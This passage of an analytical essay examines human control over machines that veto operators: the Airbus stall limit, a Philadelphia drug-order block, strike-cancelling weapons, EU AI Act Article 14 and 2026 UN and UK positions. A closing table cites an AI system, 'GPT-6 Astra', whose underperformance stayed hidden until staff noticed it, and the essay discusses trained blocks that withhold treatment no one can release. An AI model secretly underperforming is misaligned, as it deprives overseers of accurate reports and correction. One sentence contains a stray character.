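The stall limit on an Airbus is a hard veto imposed by a fixed-rule system. To apply the tracking condition, we must first decide whose reasons the system should respond to. That is easy here because the pilot, the passengers, the airline and the regulator all want the aircraft to keep flying.

A hard veto can make an aircraft's behaviour match the pilot's reasons better than the pilot's unaided control does. The crew of Air France Flight 447 stalled their aircraft after its stall protection had switched off. They caused the stall, but it went against their own reasons. With the protection working, the same pull on the stick would not have stalled the aircraft.

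Nozick's test also requires the limit not to intervene when there is no danger. It nearly always meets this requirement, but on Qantas Flight 72 the computers were responding to a false reading and would have pushed the nose down whatever the wing was doing. The limit responds very closely to one reason but cannot detect any others, including good reasons to exceed it, such as a hijacker in the cockpit.

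Responsibility can be traced beyond the pilot to the engineers who set the limit and the regulators who approved it, because they understand the limit and know they will have to answer to an accident inquiry. The pilot keeps a smaller duty. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make that check possible. Pilots neglect this duty if they never learn when the protection switches off, but not if they fail to check a program that their manual left out.

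Whether a hard veto improves tracking depends on its accuracy. In the invented example used earlier to compare vetoes with warnings, 200 of 10,000 intended actions are unsafe, so an unaided operator who carries them all out gets 200 results that go against everyone's reasons. A machine that blocks 95% of unsafe actions and 3% of safe ones lets 10 unsafe actions through and stops 294 safe ones, which makes 304 bad results. If it blocks only 0.3% of safe actions, the total falls to about 39. These totals count every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true, and the less accurate machine could still be worth having if an unsafe action did enough harm. But it would be odd to describe that machine as simply carrying out what the operators wanted. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers will have to decide how reliable a system must be, but they do not propose a threshold.

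### A soft veto: the Philadelphia drug block

People's reasons already differ in the case of the Philadelphia block. The doctor wants to treat an infection without causing a bleed, the hospital wants fewer bleeds overall, and the patient may fear one outcome more than the other. The software could recognise only one good reason for giving both drugs. So on its own it tracked the relevant reasons better than a doctor who had not read the chart, but worse than one who had.

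The software was only part of the arrangement, however. A doctor could telephone the pharmacy and give any reason, including one nobody had foreseen, and a pharmacist could act on it. This is the main advantage of a soft veto under the tracking condition, but it lasts only as long as doctors can actually get around the block. If Strom is right that some doctors meant to call and forgot, the arrangement tracked how busy those doctors were while their patients waited.

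Tracing responsibility to people seems easier at first. A hospital committee can fully understand a rule about two drugs, and a doctor who gets an order released takes on responsibility for it. But dividing the work this way is risky, because the hospital may count on doctors to call when a block is wrong, while doctors may treat the block as a decision the hospital has already made. A patient can then go three days without an antibiotic even though no one decided that this patient should.

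A trained model makes both conditions harder to check. A model that learned from past overdoses, most of which happened on the night shift, might block orders partly according to the time of day. Its record could look excellent for months, for the same reason the wolf classifier's did. Under a soft veto, repeated night calls from irritated doctors would reveal the fault. If the veto were hard and the doctors had nobody to call, the hospital would have to audit the blocked orders to find it.

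### Control by override

*Human-controllable AI* argues more firmly for operator control than the Delft philosophers do. It holds that people must be able to set a system's aims and have final authority over crucial choices. It sorts tasks by risk. An AI system may handle routine data entry alone and may propose decisions about online content under supervision, but with surgical robots and weapons it may only assist, and people must decide. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, the system must let the doctor change it, and the change must take effect. For this reason, the paper objects to designs that block human decisions.

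Giving machines less power over riskier decisions has a sound rationale, because the operator is often the last person who can notice that a case is unusual and needs the power to act on it. But applied to vetoes, this rule gives machines the least power to block a person's mistakes where those mistakes would do the most damage. A block on prescribing isotretinoin in pregnancy is easier to justify than a block on an unwise online purchase. The rule makes more sense for machines that initiate actions than for those that only block them, since a weapon that blocks a strike on a hospital has not taken over the decision to use force.

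### Control by design

Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, defends nearly the opposite view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his main example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked a threat to one. The van may carry explosives or a family, and the soldiers have seconds to judge from how it moves and where it is going. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is guessing under stress.

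Someone has to choose between missing a real threat and killing innocent people, because reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks the people who answer for military doctrine and law should make this choice in advance, so that it doesn't vary with the nerves of whoever is on duty. Humans would then exercise control mainly through the system's design. Operators would still watch for signs of a general problem, such as a drift in the pattern of attacks, but would not be the main safeguard against individual errors.

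Responsibility would follow the same route. Military law already distinguishes between honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and Santoro would apply those distinctions to engineers, procurement officers and senior leaders. An engineer who ignored a known failure would be judged more harshly than one who had followed sound procedures. This fits the tracing condition well, provided that at least one person in the chain knows enough about the system and accepts responsibility for it, rather than many people each answering for a small part.

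Santoro writes about people overriding machines, but his reasoning can be extended to machines that veto people. If a soldier's hurried judgement is too unreliable to correct a machine, the case for shielding it from a machine's correction is also weak. His argument therefore supports at least some vetoes that commanders set beforehand, as in Arkin's ethical governor.

A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002 supports the case for letting a system overrule a person. As two aircraft approached each other, their collision-avoidance systems, which only gave advice, told one crew to climb and the other to descend. An overloaded air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. They obeyed the controller, both aircraft descended, and all 71 people on board died. The systems had coordinated their instructions, which the controller could not match because those instructions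 were not visible to him. Qantas Flight 72 is the obvious counterexample, because the fault lay in the design and for a moment the captain could do nothing about it.

At Überlingen the machines had information that the controller lacked, whereas the Qantas captain knew better than his aircraft's systems that it was not stalling. Santoro's wording allows for this difference, since the operator he distrusts has "no more information than the system itself possesses" and is under extreme time pressure. Both conditions apply to the soldier watching the van, but neither applies to a specialist who has a patient's blood tests and an afternoon to make a telephone call.

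He answers the objection that war is too varied for any model by asking why one exhausted person would do better in a situation too new for a system trained on a great deal of data. Sometimes the person would not. But people who do not know what to do can often wait or ask, and the FedEx crew in 1994 found a way to deal with an attacker that no designer had planned for. Watching for general drift would also reveal that a hospital's software had begun to block too many orders, but it is little help to someone who is the only exception, such as the one patient whose rare infection requires a drug the software has blocked.

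The choice between design and override is less stark than either side suggests. The white van case supports settling the trade-off in advance, while the rare infection case supports leaving someone able to set the result aside. A system can allow for both if the person with the override knows something the machine does not and has time to use it. If neither condition holds, the override mostly adds another opportunity for error.

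### Three jobs for the human

In debates over autonomous weapons, the people in charge are expected to do three jobs. They serve as a fail-safe, catching errors that the machine's own safeguards miss. They bear accountability, so that a court can try someone for a war crime. And they act as moral agents, so that a person, not a device, decides whether another person dies. All three jobs are based on the assumption that the machine attacks and the human restrains it. Under a veto, the machine restrains the human, which affects each job differently.

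An operator under a veto remains a fail-safe against wrongful action. A crew whose missile can call off a strike can still decline to order one that the missile would allow. But a hard veto removes the operator's ability to correct a wrongful refusal by the system. In war, wrongly refusing to strike is often a less serious error than wrongly striking, though not for soldiers under fire who are waiting for help. In a hospital, a wrongful refusal may be the worse error, and someone else then has to serve as the fail-safe.

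Accountability also survives a veto, but who is accountable depends on whether the system blocks the action. A commander who orders a strike is accountable for it if it goes ahead, as with any other weapon, but if the system wrongly refuses, an inquiry has to look to whoever set its rules. International criminal law is poorly suited to this because it generally requires that an individual had intent or knowledge, and someone who set a threshold slightly too high had neither. In a medical case, a patient's family would more likely get an explanation from a hospital inquiry or a civil court.

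A天 weapon veto and a drug veto differ most in whether the operator still serves as moral agent. Critics of autonomous weapons object that nobody decided that the victim should die. When a weapon can only call off attacks, a person has still decided on every death. A drug block is different because withholding treatment can kill. If a trained model blocks an order, nobody can release it, and the patient dies, then no one decided that this patient should go without the drug. This is close to what critics of autonomous weapons fear, even though the model can only block orders.

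### Matching responsibility to authority and ability

A second test comes from the engineers Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), who try in *Meaningful human control* to turn tracking and tracing into requirements that designers can use. One requirement, borrowed from earlier research on human–machine systems, is that people should not be responsible for more than they have authority over, or have authority over more than they can handle. On this account, machines can have ability and authority, but only people can be responsible.

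A limit that prevents pilots from stalling an airliner still leaves them meaningful control, because hardly any airline pilot can do anything useful with a stalled airliner. The limit removes authority that pilots lack the ability to use. Their responsibility has to shrink by the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with US aviation rules that give the pilot in command "final authority".

The Philadelphia block fails the rule because the machine had more authority than ability. It had authority over the specialist's patient as well as the junior doctor's, but it had no access to the specialist's plan for daily blood tests. The specialist had more ability than authority. The rule allows that as long as nobody blames the specialist for what the block prevented, but it still wastes the specialist's expertise.

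Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make conflicting recommendations about hard vetoes, perhaps without noticing. They want every AI system to have explicit moral limits on what it ought to do, as well as technical limits on what it can do. A hammer, for example, can be used as a weapon, but that is not an acceptable use. They recommend flight envelope protection as a model for enforcing some of these limits. Yet they also ask for a reasonable way to overrule the machine, and want people to decide when a system should go beyond its limits. An Airbus pilot cannot overrule the flight envelope protection in normal operation. The recommendations can be reconciled if somebody other than the operator can lift the limit, or if nobody ever has a good reason to cross it. Very few limits outside a cockpit meet the second condition, and even inside one a few do not.

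### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to halt the system in a safe state. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

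The postponement of July 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It moved the start to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

A hard veto over an operator can comply with Article 14, because the article gives the power to reverse an output to the overseer, who need not be the operator. Suppose a trained model blocks a doctor's order and the doctor cannot override it. If a duty pharmacist has the training and authority to release the order, the hospital has an overseer who can reverse that output. If nobody can release it, the arrangement seems to conflict with the article's plain wording. The provider could point out that the duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The duties are not yet in force, so no court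 has ruled on the scope of that phrase.

The drafters may not have considered what a stop button should do on a system that vetoes orders. Stopping a machine that acts usually means that nothing further happens, but stopping a system that vetoes could either let every order through unchecked or leave every order blocked. Neither outcome is obviously the safe one. Keeping the block may be better for a pair of drugs that can wait an hour, while letting orders through with a warning may be better in an emergency department. A provider would have to decide this before selling the system.

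Article 14 also applies to fewer vetoes than one might expect. The Act does not cover military systems, leaves the detailed rules for aircraft and cars to other legislation, and mostly excludes software that only applies rules written by people. Article 14 would therefore not apply to the Airbus limit, a weapon that calls off strikes or the Philadelphia block. The article aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so it would give little support to a doctor who objects to a block only on grounds of professional freedom.

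### The United Nations and Britain in November 2026

On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed full negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

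The countries will work from a report that their expert group adopted in September. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But the final version no longer refers to predictability, explainability or traceability. These are close to what the tracing condition requires, because people cannot take informed responsibility for a weapon whose behaviour they have no way to understand.

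The report defines the weapons in question as those that identify, select and engage a target with lethal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A missile that can only call off a strike ordered by a person does none of this, so it falls outside the definition. The definition might still cover it indirectly. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari notes that the definition includes any combination of weapons and components "operating together". A draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required them to be "functionally integrated". The expert group's chair says the new wording means the same. Sari doubts this and thinks a sensor might now count as part of a weapon because it is capable of contributing to an attack. If so, a device that looks for red crosses could need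 a legal review as part of an autonomous weapon. The text would still not cover how that device should treat the soldiers it overrules.

The International Committee of the Red Cross responded to the Geneva decision by repeating that states must never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Taken literally, this would also rule out a weapon that blocks an order to bomb a hospital. The committee can hardly intend that, so its statement makes sense only as a rule about decisions to kill.

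Britain's position is broader. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" that he wants other countries to accept: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves good ends such as medicine. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

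Neither the UN decision nor Burnham's call addresses a machine that restrains people. Burnham's principle could forbid or permit such a machine, depending on what "humans" means. If it means each person who uses a machine, the principle rules out the stall limit on every Airbus. If it means people collectively, the principle would permit even a very strict veto, as long as a government or regulator could change it.

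### Control by whom

Much of the dispute arises because people use "meaningful control" to refer to three kinds of control. The operator may be able to get past a block, someone else may be able to lift it or at least change the rule and be accountable for it, and the public may be able to change the rule through a legislature or regulator. The table shows each kind separately for five arrangements.

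| Arrangement | This operator | Some human | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus stall limit | No, in normal operation | Over the rule, but rarely in time for a particular flight | Through aviation regulators |
| Philadelphia drug block | Yes, by calling the pharmacy | Yes, a pharmacist or the hospital | Very little |
| Speed assistance in EU cars | Yes | Yes | Yes, through elected bodies |
| Trained drug block that nobody can lift | No | Over the rule only | Depends on regulation |
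| GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance | Only after noticing it | Not until OpenAI's staff noticed | No |

Tracking and tracing require the middle kind of control, which is why an Airbus can be under meaningful human control while its pilot is not in full control of it. This also explains why *Human-controllable AI* and the Modern War Institute article can both claim to defend human control. The first refers to control by the operator, and the second to control by the people who design the system and approve its use.

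More of one kind of control can mean less of another. A legislature that requires cars to stop drunk people from driving deliberately gives the public more control and the driver less. If a chatbot developer let users click past every refusal but gave the public no say in the chatbot's rules, users would gain control and the public would lose it, and Pettit would still count this as domination.

The patient in Philadelphia had none of the three in any useful form. Even public control would have done little to help that night. A legislature can decide which drugs a hospital may block and who must be on call to release them, but getting a drug released still depends on someone at the hospital answering the telephone.
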